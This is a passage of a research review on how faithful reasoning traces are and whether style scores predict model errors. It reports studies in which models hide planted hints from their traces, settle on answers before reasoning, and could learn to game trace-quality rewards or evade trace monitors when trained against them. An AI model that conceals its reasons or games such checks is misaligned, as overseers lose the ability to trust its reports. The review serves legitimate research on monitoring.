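A model writes its trace before the answer, so the trace may work more like rough notes than an explanation given afterwards. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to treat the trace as an "externalized computational state" instead of a message to a reader. Such a trace could help the model reach an answer without accurately showing a reader how it got there. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace accurately reports what produced the answer.

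### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what produced a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves.

1. They ask a question and record the model's answer, say B.
2. They ask it again with an added hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. If the answer changes to C, they take the hint to be the cause.
4. They check whether the trace mentions the hint. If it doesn't, they count the trace as unfaithful.

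Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied this method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

Those questions were multiple-choice, and a list of options is already a kind of hint. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) used 400 mathematics and logic problems without options. It attributed some hints to a professor and labelled others as restricted data. The results for correct hints on competition mathematics were as follows.

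| Model and hint | Right answers | Traces that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 17.5% | – |
| GPT-4o, professor | 47.9% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, restricted data | 70.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, none | 68.5% | – |
| Gemini 2 Flash, professor | 94.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, restricted data | 92.5% | 5.7% |

The last column covers all answers, including those the hint didn't affect, so a low figure alone is weak evidence. But the professor's hint raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 30 points, and only 4% of its traces mentioned the hint, so at most about one in seven of the answers it corrected can have acknowledged it. Gemini's figures are less certain, because the researchers discarded more than a quarter of its responses for breaking the required format.

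Gemini mentioned hints much more often when they took the form of a sum to work out, doing so in 78% of traces on these problems when the sum had two operators. A model may need to write down such a sum to use it, whereas it can copy a finished answer without mentioning it. However, GPT-4o, which like Gemini is an old model, mentioned the same hints only 14% of the time, so the need to calculate doesn't guarantee disclosure.

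A model's activations can reveal a hint's influence at least as well as its written reasoning does. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes on activations to predict the model's use of a hint. Probes applied before the trace began were as accurate as a language model that read the whole trace, and probes applied after the trace were more accurate.

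### Incomplete or unfaithful

A trace would need to be extremely long to mention everything that affected an answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) therefore argues that the hint test mislabels incomplete traces as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava reran the test on several open-weight models and examined the traces that failed.

In one test, researchers replaced each reasoning trace that never mentioned the hint with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of these traces in many settings, and for 72% in the most favourable one.

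They also sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. With 16 traces, that chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, but it stayed below 50% for two other small models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or formatting, the chance barely rose with more traces in any of the three models. Even where the chance is close to 90%, a single trace may be unlikely to mention the hint. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%.

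Their strongest evidence comes from mixing the two versions of a question. They gave the model the original question, without the hint, together with the trace it had written when the hint was present. They then calculated:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the hinted trace) − P(hinted answer, given the original trace)

Suppose the hinted answer has a 10% probability with the original trace and 35% with the hinted one. The hint's indirect effect, through the trace, is then 25 percentage points, even though the trace doesn't mention the hint. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero in all three small models on all three question sets. For a hint placed in the metadata, Qwen3-32B sometimes showed a negative effect, meaning that its trace made the hinted answer less likely.

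The study's main weakness is the language model that classified whether traces mentioned hints. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it detected only 31% of the real ones. The three-dots results held when the researchers kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words, but the 90% figure still depends on this model's classifications.

Zaman and Srivastava decoded the models' activations into words at each point in traces that never mentioned the professor. Words related to the hint often appeared in the decoded activations around "however" and "on the other hand", which a dictionary program may count as differentiation when it scores complexity. Some of these phrases may mark the point where an unmentioned hint redirects the reasoning, rather than where the model evaluates a second view. The decoding method is too coarse to show how often that happens.

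There is no definitive test of whether a trace is faithful. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that faithfulness has no gold standard, and that human judgements of it may be unsound because people can't see enough of a model's internal reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve it on others.

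### Right answers with invalid traces

A trace's validity is easier to establish than its faithfulness, because a program can check each step of the trace for some problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems in which every quantity has a known definition. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands gets the right total from the wrong quantity, so the program rejects it.

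The researchers trained the models only on valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems, with 4,096 examples at each length. The last column below shows how well validity would separate right from wrong answers if every wrong answer had an invalid trace. Nearly all of them should, although the program can miss a step that uses the right quantities but the wrong operation.

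| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with invalid traces | Approximate AUROC of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 0.96 |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 0.84 |

On the longest problems, nearly a third of the right answers came with invalid traces. Just over half of those traces had no faults in format or arithmetic, so a reader could have found the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem. An invalid trace would still be a useful warning of a wrong answer, but a weaker one than on familiar problems.

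Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. In the mildest version, they scrambled roughly the first fifth of each trace. The model learned to write scrambled openings too, so none of its traces were valid, yet it got 60.1% of the longest problems right, slightly more than the model trained on clean traces. Validity would have an AUROC of 0.5 for this model because its traces are invalid whether its answers are right or wrong.

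Heavier scrambling reduced accuracy, but partly unreadable traces could still help. With 29% of the text scrambled, a model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. Traces copied from unrelated problems did not help. A model trained on them solved 82% of problems of familiar length, compared with 88% for the model without traces.

Some apparent signs of good reasoning also came from the training text. The model trained on clean traces almost never calculated an unnecessary quantity, which might look like planning. But for another model, trained on traces that calculated every quantity, only 40% of traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps. A model could learn a differentiated style from its training text in the same way.

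Puduppully and colleagues stress that their experiments don't measure faithfulness. A model may reason usefully inside even when its written trace is invalid, and it may not have used the steps it wrote even when they are valid. They also say that results from small models and artificial problems can't be extended directly to frontier systems, whose traces need their own tests.

### When the answer settles

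If a model has settled on an answer before it starts writing, weighing views in the trace may have little effect on that answer. Sarfati and colleagues looked for early answers in two models trained to forecast news events. In the smaller, eight-billion-parameter model, a probe applied at the end of the prompt predicted which forecasts would be right with an AUROC of about 0.76. The confidence the model stated after reasoning had the same AUROC, so reasoning seems to have added little information about which forecasts to trust.

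When made to answer without reasoning, the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, and its stated confidence hardly changed (a rank correlation of .90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right one only 4% of the time and to the same wrong one 72% of the time.

The traces also did not reflect some of the evidence behind the forecasts. The researchers removed news articles from the smaller model's prompts, one at a time. In 460 cases, the removal moved the stated probability by more than five points, but in 107 of these (23%) the trace changed no more than it would between repeated runs on the same prompt. They measured changes in the traces by overlap in words and characters, which could miss a change in how two considerations are connected. When the researchers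 instead added a misleading article, the model adopted the article's claim and cited it on 81% of questions, and adopted it without citing it on only 2.5%.

How early a model settles on an answer depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared how well probes and a reader model, which saw only the trace so far, could identify the final answer. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probes could identify the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B well before the text revealed them. On harder science questions, the probes and the reader model improved at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that its written reasoning helped produce the answer. For GPT-OSS, there was still a gap on these questions, but it was smaller than on MMLU-Redux.

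On one recall question about the phrase "New World Order", a probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence from the start, but the model still went through all four options three times. A scorer could easily mistake that for an open-minded search.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) studied only traces in which reasoning improved the outcome. It cut each trace off after every sentence and had the model answer at each point. The model usually went from no clear answer to its final one within a single sentence. That sentence often came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for Gemma 4, and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS 20B. The later text often contained hedging and rechecking but left the answer unchanged. A complexity score averaged over a whole Gemma trace would therefore mostly measure text that had little or no influence on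 the answer.

Changing the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces confirmed the difference. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers up to the point where the answer settled, and in 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after that point.

Models can also write reasons for a decision that someone else has imposed. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell from a model's activations, before it wrote anything, whether it would use an external tool. Altering those activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the model often justified the new choice in its trace.

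Predicting an answer early doesn't prove that it is fixed, though. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports some success in decoding one reasoning model's answers in advance, but little success in changing them through the model's activations.

### Uncertainty inside the model

Written doubt can reflect a model's internal state even when it has no effect on the answer. Boppana and colleagues divided 522 of DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux into those where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout and those where it didn't. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others. This supports using the amount of doubt in a whole trace as a sign of uncertainty. The timing of single remarks was less informative, because they tended to come before changes in the probe's confidence, come after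 them, or show no clear relation to them, depending on the model and the questions.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) linked internal uncertainty more directly to errors. They had language models write pairs of stories that expressed opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each concept, they computed a direction by taking the difference between a model's average activations on the two sets of stories. They then measured how closely Qwen3-8B's activations matched these directions as it worked through 698 mathematics and science questions.

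Correct and incorrect traces began with similar uncertainty. The correct ones were then less uncertain on average and shifted sharply towards confidence near the end, while the incorrect ones remained uncertain. Incorrect traces also matched the directions for planning and slow thinking more closely, although both sound like signs of careful reasoning.

These are averages from one small model, and they don't show how well the features would identify a particular wrong answer. Question difficulty may explain some of the difference. The activations also come from the model processing its own trace, so they may partly reflect phrases such as "so the answer must be". Scherbakov and colleagues caution that a strong match is evidence for a concept but doesn't identify the mechanism.

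### Does prediction require faithfulness?

A barometer can predict a storm without causing it, because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. A style score might predict errors in a similar way, and the argument for this has four premises.

1. *A score can predict errors without describing or causing them.* It only needs to differ, on average, between right and wrong answers. The *SELFDOUBT* study didn't check whether traces were faithful, yet 96% of the answers without hedging were right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers related evidence from predicting what a model will do. Models' explanations of their own answers improved such predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and reasoning traces led to the same conclusion.

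2. *An unfaithful trace can still differ between right and wrong answers.* Internal uncertainty could affect both the wording and the chance of error, as the results of Boppana and colleagues and of Scherbakov and colleagues suggest. The hint experiments don't refute this, since a trace can omit the professor and still show doubt. But none of these studies measured differentiation or integration, so the premise has support for expressions of doubt and not yet for complexity.

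3. *The relationship carries over to a new task or model only if whatever produces it works the same way there.* Validity was a nearly perfect guide to one small model's answers on familiar problems, a weaker guide on longer ones, and no guide at all for an equally accurate model trained on scrambled traces. The AUROC of the forecasting model's stated confidence fell from 0.76 to 0.59 on questions from a new source. Even TRACT, whose scores barely changed when researchers removed the final answers, was useful on some tasks and worse than guessing on others.

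4. *A correlation doesn't reveal what produces it.* Researchers have to change something and observe the result, as Scalena and colleagues did by altering numbers and Zaman and Srivastava did by swapping traces. No published study appears to have done this with differentiation or integration, for example by removing a stated trade-off from a trace and checking whether the answer changes.

If these premises are right, a reasoning-style score could help predict errors for the model and kind of question researchers tested it on, even if the model's traces are unfaithful. Researchers would have little reason to expect the score to work elsewhere until they tested it there or learned what connects it to errors. Training a model to score well could also break that connection.

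A reasoning-style score could be useful even if the trace doesn't cause the answer, where internal uncertainty produces both the doubtful wording and the errors. But the score would then miss errors that the model is internally certain about, such as a misremembered fact.

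## What happens when models are trained or prompted to score well?

A score that predicts errors in ordinary traces may stop doing so once a model is trained or prompted to score well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value when people make it a target. The small models trained on scrambled traces showed that training can change how a trace looks with little effect on accuracy. A model trained to score well on complexity may learn to mention a second consideration without giving it any weight.

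### Three kinds of pressure

A prompt is the mildest way to push a model toward a higher score. Suppose a user asks whether a tram line will open by June and adds, "Consider both sides before you answer." The model may find a good reason to expect a delay and lower its confidence, improving both its score and its judgement. Or it may write, "On the other hand, delays are always possible," and give the same answer with the same confidence. AutoIC could still score the paragraph 3 instead of 1.

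A prompt that raised every score equally would still mislead anyone using an equation fitted to older traces. If P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1 − s)), where s is the style score, a score of 2 means a 27% chance of error and a score of 3 means 12%. Adding one point to a trace that scored 2 would therefore cut its estimated risk by more than half without changing its answer. An equal increase would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the AUROC could fall if the prompt raised the scores of weak traces more than those of strong ones. AutoIC caps differentiation points, so a few stock phrases in every trace could give them all a score of 3.

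Training that rewards the score directly is a stronger pressure, because the scorer's feedback shapes the model. In GRPO, a program samples several responses to one question and compares each response's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four traces reach the same answer and have complexity scores of 1, 1, 2 and 4. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so the last trace is 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. This is its advantage, and training makes text like it more likely. The advantage is the same whether the trace scored 4 for discussing a real trade-off or for using phrases that score well. Over thousands of repetitions, the model will tend to learn whichever is easier to produce.

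Training can also favour a style indirectly, when the people or programs that grade answers give it higher scores. In *Cueing Complex Thought*, Houck (2013) had people read simple or complex paragraphs on a topic. Readers found the complex paragraphs more persuasive and were more likely to agree with the opinions in them. Houck had not predicted this result, so it needs replication. If graders of model answers share this preference, a developer who rewards high ratings could make answers more complex, including wrong ones, without measuring complexity.

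### Forecasters judged on their explanations

The Good Judgment Project put people under similar pressure. In its fourth year, it told some forecasters it would judge them only on their process, meaning how well their explanations followed its guidelines for good forecasting. It judged others on accuracy, and a third group on both.

Using data from all four years, Karvetski and colleagues estimated that judging people on process added 20.6 words to the average explanation but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations. The project's training in probability added 15.9 words and improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations.

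These two effects could not have been distinguished by a complexity score. In the same study, each extra word was associated with about 0.006 more points of dialectical complexity. At a given length, judging on process added another 0.02 points, and probability training added 0.04. The total increase is therefore about 0.14 points both for judging on process (20.6 extra words × 0.006 + 0.02) and for probability training (15.9 extra words × 0.006 + 0.04).

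The averages for the fourth year alone are less favourable to judging people on process. All the forecasters in this table had received the training.

| Forecasters | Judged on | Average words | Standardised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | No process criteria | 45.9 | 0.01 |
| Working alone | Process | 61.9 | 0.00 |
| Working alone | Process and accuracy | 57.5 | 0.09 |
| In teams | No process criteria | 53.6 | 0.21 |
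| In teams | Process | 73.2 | 0.18 |
| In teams | Process and accuracy | 68.4 | 0.22 |

People judged on process alone wrote 16 to 20 more words than those with no process criteria but were no more accurate. The table leaves out people who wrote too little for the analysis, so the groups may not be perfectly comparable.

The guidelines themselves were sensible. The experiment's *Appendix* reproduces a letter that told forecasters part of their process score would come from behaviour with "a proven track record of predicting forecasting accuracy". Forecasters also reported which of ten guidelines they had used, and in every group, those who reported more were more accurate, by 0.040 on a rescaled Brier score for each extra guideline per forecast. So the pressure had not turned guideline use into what the appendix calls "ritualistic box checking".

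But at the same level of guideline use, the process group's Brier score was 0.098 worse than that of the group judged on accuracy. Guideline counts would have ranked forecasters about equally well within either group, but using them to compare forecasters across the groups would have overrated those judged on process, who needed about two and a half more guidelines per forecast (0.098 / 0.040) to match the others' accuracy. The group judged on both scored 0.037 worse than the accuracy group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

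Readers preferred the explanations written under process accountability. Other forecasters, who didn't know which group had written each comment, gave 105,216 usefulness ratings to 9,812 comments. Comments from the process group scored 0.17 points higher than those from the accuracy group, but the gap shrank to 0.01 after the researchers adjusted for length and the number of guidelines used. Forecasters whose comments were rated more useful also tended to forecast better (an absolute correlation of .27), but the process group got higher ratings for extra text that had not improved its forecasts.

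However, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that accountability has improved calibration under some conditions, including those of the 1987 personality experiment.

### Complexity as a strategy

People can also adjust the complexity of their language to suit a purpose. *The Strategic Manipulation of Linguistic Complexity* (Repke, Conway and Houck, 2018) compared two theories of lying. One predicts that lies will be simpler than honest statements because lying is mentally tiring, and the other that liars will raise or lower their complexity according to what seems useful. Three studies of deceptive statements, from real life and from experiments, supported the second theory.

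An earlier paper, *Two ways to be complex and why they matter*, shows that when people argued for a position they didn't hold, they gave more developed reasons for it (elaborative complexity) and dealt less with objections to it (dialectical complexity). A model rewarded for overall complexity could similarly raise its score by building a more elaborate case for a wrong answer. Rewarding only dialectical complexity would prevent this, but the model might then raise its score by merely appearing to consider objections, which the liars in these studies had no particular reason to do.

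Milder pressures don't reliably raise people's complexity scores. In Houck's study, reading a complex paragraph did not lead people to write more complex ones. In *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, Ploger (2018) told some of the 185 students that they would have to explain their views on subjects such as abortion and gun ownership to another person. This raised neither their integrative complexity nor their ratio of dialectical to elaborative complexity. However, more of the students who were told this dropped out, which may have hidden an effect. Neither study taught people what earns a high score. No published study appears to have coached people to score higher and then tested whether their judgements became more accurate.

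### Rewarding reasoning that supports the answer

Rewarding a model for the quality of its traces can be worthwhile. The researchers behind *CoRA* (June 2026) trained three small open-weight models to be confident only when their reasoning justified it. The models wrote eight responses to each multiple-choice question. A judge model rated how well each trace supported the chosen answer, without knowing which answer was right. Each response then earned this reward:

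R = A(1 + λT) − γ(1 − A)C − β max(C − Q, 0)

A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and Q is the judge's rating, from 0 to 1. T is higher when C and Q are both high and close together, and λ, γ and β are fixed weights. The reward is higher for well-supported right answers, and lower for confident wrong answers and for any confidence that exceeds the support.

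A model could also game the formula. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 and a rating of 0.6 receives −0.9γ − 0.3β. If a more convincing trace raised the rating to 0.9, the second penalty would disappear, even though the answer would still be wrong and the confidence would still be 0.9.

After training the models, the researchers tested whether surface features of the wording could predict which answers were right. The table gives the AUROCs for the original models, versions trained only on correctness, and versions trained with the full reward.

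| Questions and model | Original | Correctness only | *CoRA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA, Ministral 3 8B | 0.820 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| MathQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.665 | 0.592 | 0.741 |
| MathQA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.694 | 0.670 | 0.695 |
| MedQA, Ministral 3 8B | 0.588 | 0.613 | 0.572 |
| MedQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.552 | 0.539 | 0.591 |
| MedQA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.537 | 0.503 | 0.554 |
| OpenBookQA, Ministral 3 8B | 0.610 | 0.568 | 0.627 |
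| OpenBookQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.495 | 0.542 | 0.581 |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.560 | 0.489 | 0.503 |

The most striking gain is Qwen2.5's on mathematics, where AUROC rose from 0.592 after correctness training to 0.741 with *CoRA*. The original model scored 0.665, so about half of that gain only reverses the drop from correctness training. Across all nine rows, the average is 0.613 for the original models, 0.594 after correctness training and 0.634 with *CoRA*. Each test had 500 questions, which gives an AUROC like Qwen2.5's in mathematics a standard error of about 0.03, so most of the differences could be due to chance. On medical and elementary science questions, wording remained a poor guide to correctness.

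These results show that a reward for trace quality need not make wording less informative. They don't show that a score stays predictive when it is used as the reward, because the reward used the judge's ratings, while the AUROCs come from separate features such as word choice. The researchers also fitted a new equation to each trained model, and the original model's equation might have done worse.

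In one case, ratings from a judge rose much more than accuracy. On medical questions, Gemma's average rating from a second judge, which had played no part in training, went from 81% to 94%, while its accuracy went from 52% to 56%. The gap between confidence and support shrank from 18 points to 6. If Gemma was overconfident throughout, the reported calibration errors imply that its average confidence only fell from about 99% to 98%, so nearly all the improvement came from the judge rating the traces higher. The traces may really have supported the chosen answers better, since that is what the judge was asked to rate, but 44% of the answers were still wrong after training.

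### Rewarding efficient reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a reward model, a separate model that scores traces. It was trained on 103,000 comparisons in which DeepSeek-V3.2 judged which of two traces better stayed on course, justified its steps and avoided waste. The researchers used only traces that had reached the right answer, to separate the quality of a trace from the correctness of its answer.

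They first used the reward model to choose among finished traces, without changing the model that wrote them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition was 44.7% with one attempt and 64.0% when the reward model picked the best of 16. Accuracy kept rising as the number of attempts grew, so the score remained useful under this amount of selection.

Then they used it to train other models, with the reward:

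r = v × (1 − α + α × sigmoid(t))

Here v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the trace's score, and the sigmoid function maps t to the range from 0 to 1. With α at 0.2, a right answer receives a reward between 0.8 and 1, depending on its trace, and a wrong answer receives 0 regardless of its trace. Training with this reward raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points over training on correctness alone in three small models, on both mathematics and broader tests. DeepSeek-V3.2 also preferred the resulting traces, but that is weaker evidence because it had supplied the original preferences.

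Multiplying by v keeps the model from sacrificing accuracy for style, much as the forecasters judged on both process and accuracy stayed accurate. It does less to keep the score useful for predicting errors. A model has no certain way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones while it is writing, so a style learned from its correct answers will probably spread to its incorrect ones too.

This style is also quite unlike dialectical complexity, since Zhang and colleagues count unnecessary branching, repeated rechecking and unnecessary hedging as faults. A model trained this way might hedge less regardless of its uncertainty. If training had removed every hedge from the traces in the *SELFDOUBT* study without changing any answers, the accuracy of unhedged answers would have fallen from 96% to about 80%.

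### Which scores are easiest to inflate

No published study appears to have trained models to do well on different kinds of style score to see which score fails first, so the comparison has to be based on how the scores work.

Dictionary scores are the easiest to inflate, because adding a stock phrase is enough to raise them. A model wouldn't need to know the word list, since training would reinforce any phrase that raised the score.

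A language model used as a grader can detect that a sentence such as "On the other hand, delays are always possible" adds nothing. To raise its rating, the model being graded has to produce something that reads like a real consideration, which is harder and may sometimes improve the answer. But a grader that sees only the text can't determine whether the consideration affected the conclusion, and it may have biases, such as favoring longer answers. Using several graders helps if their biases differ. Changing the grader is not always enough, though, because one that was not used in training rated Gemma's medical traces highly.

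Measures that use many samples differ in how easily a model can inflate them. Averaging a style score over ten traces reduces random error but not inflation, because a phrase the model has learned to use everywhere will appear in all ten. Sampling agreement is much harder to influence through wording because it compares the answers. A model could still inflate it by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong, and a reward for agreement would encourage this.

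### Keeping a score out of training

Training a model against a monitor that reads its traces can make the traces less informative, because the model may learn to avoid what the monitor detects without changing the underlying behaviour. Keeping the monitor's score out of training removes the most direct incentive to do this. Hedging in today's traces is useful partly because, as far as anyone knows, developers have not trained models to hedge only when they are wrong or to stop hedging when they are wrong.

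Developers who keep a score out of training give up whatever it could have taught the model, and the gains that Zhang and colleagues report suggest that this loss can be real. A developer could train on one measure of trace quality and reserve another for detecting errors, but the second stays reliable only if the two respond to different things. Training a model against a grader that gives balanced-sounding prose higher marks would inflate a complexity score almost as surely as rewarding that score directly.

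Developers can also optimize for a score without including it in the reward. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the most complex traces, it has selected for complexity. It does the same if it rewrites a prompt until the scores improve. In both cases, testing the model's accuracy on questions with known answers would show whether its judgement had improved along with its score.

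## How strong is the signal in practice, and how should it be tested?

A style score may be too weak to use even if nobody trains a model against it. The strongest correlation that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found between hedging and accuracy was −.24, for DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics, where the model got 72.5% of the answers right. No comparable figure exists for integrative complexity, but we can ask how useful a complexity score would be if its correlation with accuracy were equally strong.

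### From a correlation to a list of flagged answers

Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The correlation r and the share of right answers p then determine the distance d between the two averages, in standard deviations:

d = r / √(p(1 − p)(1 − r²))

Ignoring the sign, a correlation of .24 with 72.5% of answers right gives d = 0.55. The AUROC is Φ(d/√2), or about 0.65, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

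If a signal of that strength is applied to 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, with the threshold set to flag 10% of the right answers, it will flag about 23% of the wrong ones. This is because the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average for right answers but only 0.73 above the average for wrong ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 23 | 77 | 100 |
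| Right answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All answers | 113 | 887 | 1,000 |

Only about one flag in five marks a real error.

Real data give a similar result without relying on bell curves. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) studied hedging in the answers, not the traces, of five open-weight models. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, but that share is high partly because about 44% of all the answers were wrong. If the models hedged at the same rates but got only 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, hedging would flag 25 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so again only one flagged answer in five would be an error.

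The signal's usefulness depends on what happens to a flagged answer. If a company can check only 113 of the 1,000 answers, it would find about 11 errors by picking answers at random and 23 by checking the flagged ones. That is about five checks per error instead of ten. The signal would therefore make review worthwhile where catching an error is worth the effort of between five and ten checks.

Blocking flagged answers automatically would be much harder to justify, because it would withhold 90 right answers to stop 23 wrong ones. Unflagged answers are only slightly more reliable than average, with 8.7% wrong compared with 10% overall.

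### Stated confidence and a second sample

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how well the main alternatives to style measures perform. They tested three mid-sized open-weight reasoning models on 17 sets of questions, sampling up to ten traces per question. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Signal | Traces per question | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities |
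|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Sampling agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Sampling agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The combined score averages the share of traces that reach the most common answer and the mean confidence stated in those traces. If two traces both answer 12, with 90% and 80% confidence, the score is (1 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.925. The combined score did better with two traces than either measure alone did with eight.

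Under the earlier assumptions, a signal with an AUROC of 0.71 would flag 31 of the 100 wrong answers along with 90 right ones, and a signal with an AUROC of 0.84 would flag 55 of the wrong answers. The hypothetical style score flagged 23. These comparisons are rough because the AUROCs come from different models and questions.

The style score's low compute requirement is a stronger reason to use it than its performance. Generating a second trace roughly doubles the compute needed for an answer, whereas a dictionary program can score an existing trace with almost none. A language model scorer needs more compute than a dictionary program because it has to read the whole trace. Asking a model to state its confidence also takes little compute, although *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) notes that this adds output and may change the answer.

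Del and colleagues also tried something close to a model-scored style measure. In a second pass, a model read each trace for hedging and signs of certainty, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. This method had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.72, the lowest among six ways of estimating confidence. A pass that checked the validity and consistency of the steps reached 0.71 to 0.76 on the same traces.

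A style score could still help where other measures fail. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that small models gave the highest possible confidence to between 87% and 97% of their answers, so their stated confidence can't rank most of those answers against each other.

Repeated sampling has a different weakness, which is that it can't expose a mistake that all the samples share. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else about them. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. The wording of the traces might still reveal these shared mistakes.

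Althoubi's other results give some reason for doubt. A learned combination of six signals gave no improvement outside the mathematics problems used to fit it, and confidence-weighted voting did not clearly beat a simple majority vote in any of 280 tests. But those tests were about choosing among answers, and a signal that doesn't help with that may still help a person decide what to check.

One option is to use the style score to decide which questions get a second trace. In the example above, that would require 113 extra traces instead of 1,000.

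### A score that only finds the hard questions

Incremental validity is what a measure predicts beyond what measures that are easier to compute or already in use predict. A score can have a good AUROC and still have no incremental validity. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and a scorer labels each of the model's traces as complex or simple.

| Questions | Complex traces with wrong answers | Simple traces with wrong answers |
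|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 34 of 100 (34%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Overall, complex traces end in wrong answers more than twice as often as simple ones, and complexity predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.62. But among questions of the same difficulty, the model is no more likely to be wrong after a complex trace than after a simple one. Difficulty alone has an AUROC of 0.70, and adding complexity does not change that.

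Hedging may partly reflect how hard a question is. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that the typical share of hedged sentences was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in signals from inside the model. They used four measures of how strongly five models favoured particular next tokens as they wrote. For every model, all four measures were better at identifying the questions it tended to get right than at identifying the right attempts at a single question.

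A signal that only tracks difficulty can still reduce computation. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in a response to decide how many responses to generate for each question, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. Accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 responses, and the number of generated tokens fell by 82%. A style score would need to outperform other easily computed signs of difficulty, such as trace length, to be useful here.

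Some text measures have passed a test of incremental validity. Pandey and colleagues found that adding the hedge-to-verify ratio to stated confidence raised the AUROC in 16 of 21 combinations of model and question set. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) is closer to complexity scoring because it applies a scheme devised for people, an educational classification of kinds of thinking. The shares of each kind and the moves between them predicted correctness better than length alone, though difficulty could still explain this result.

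However, when Vanhoyweghen and colleagues added length, emotional tone and the hedging rate to a list of 25 error-related words, their predictions did not significantly improve.

### A study that could settle the question

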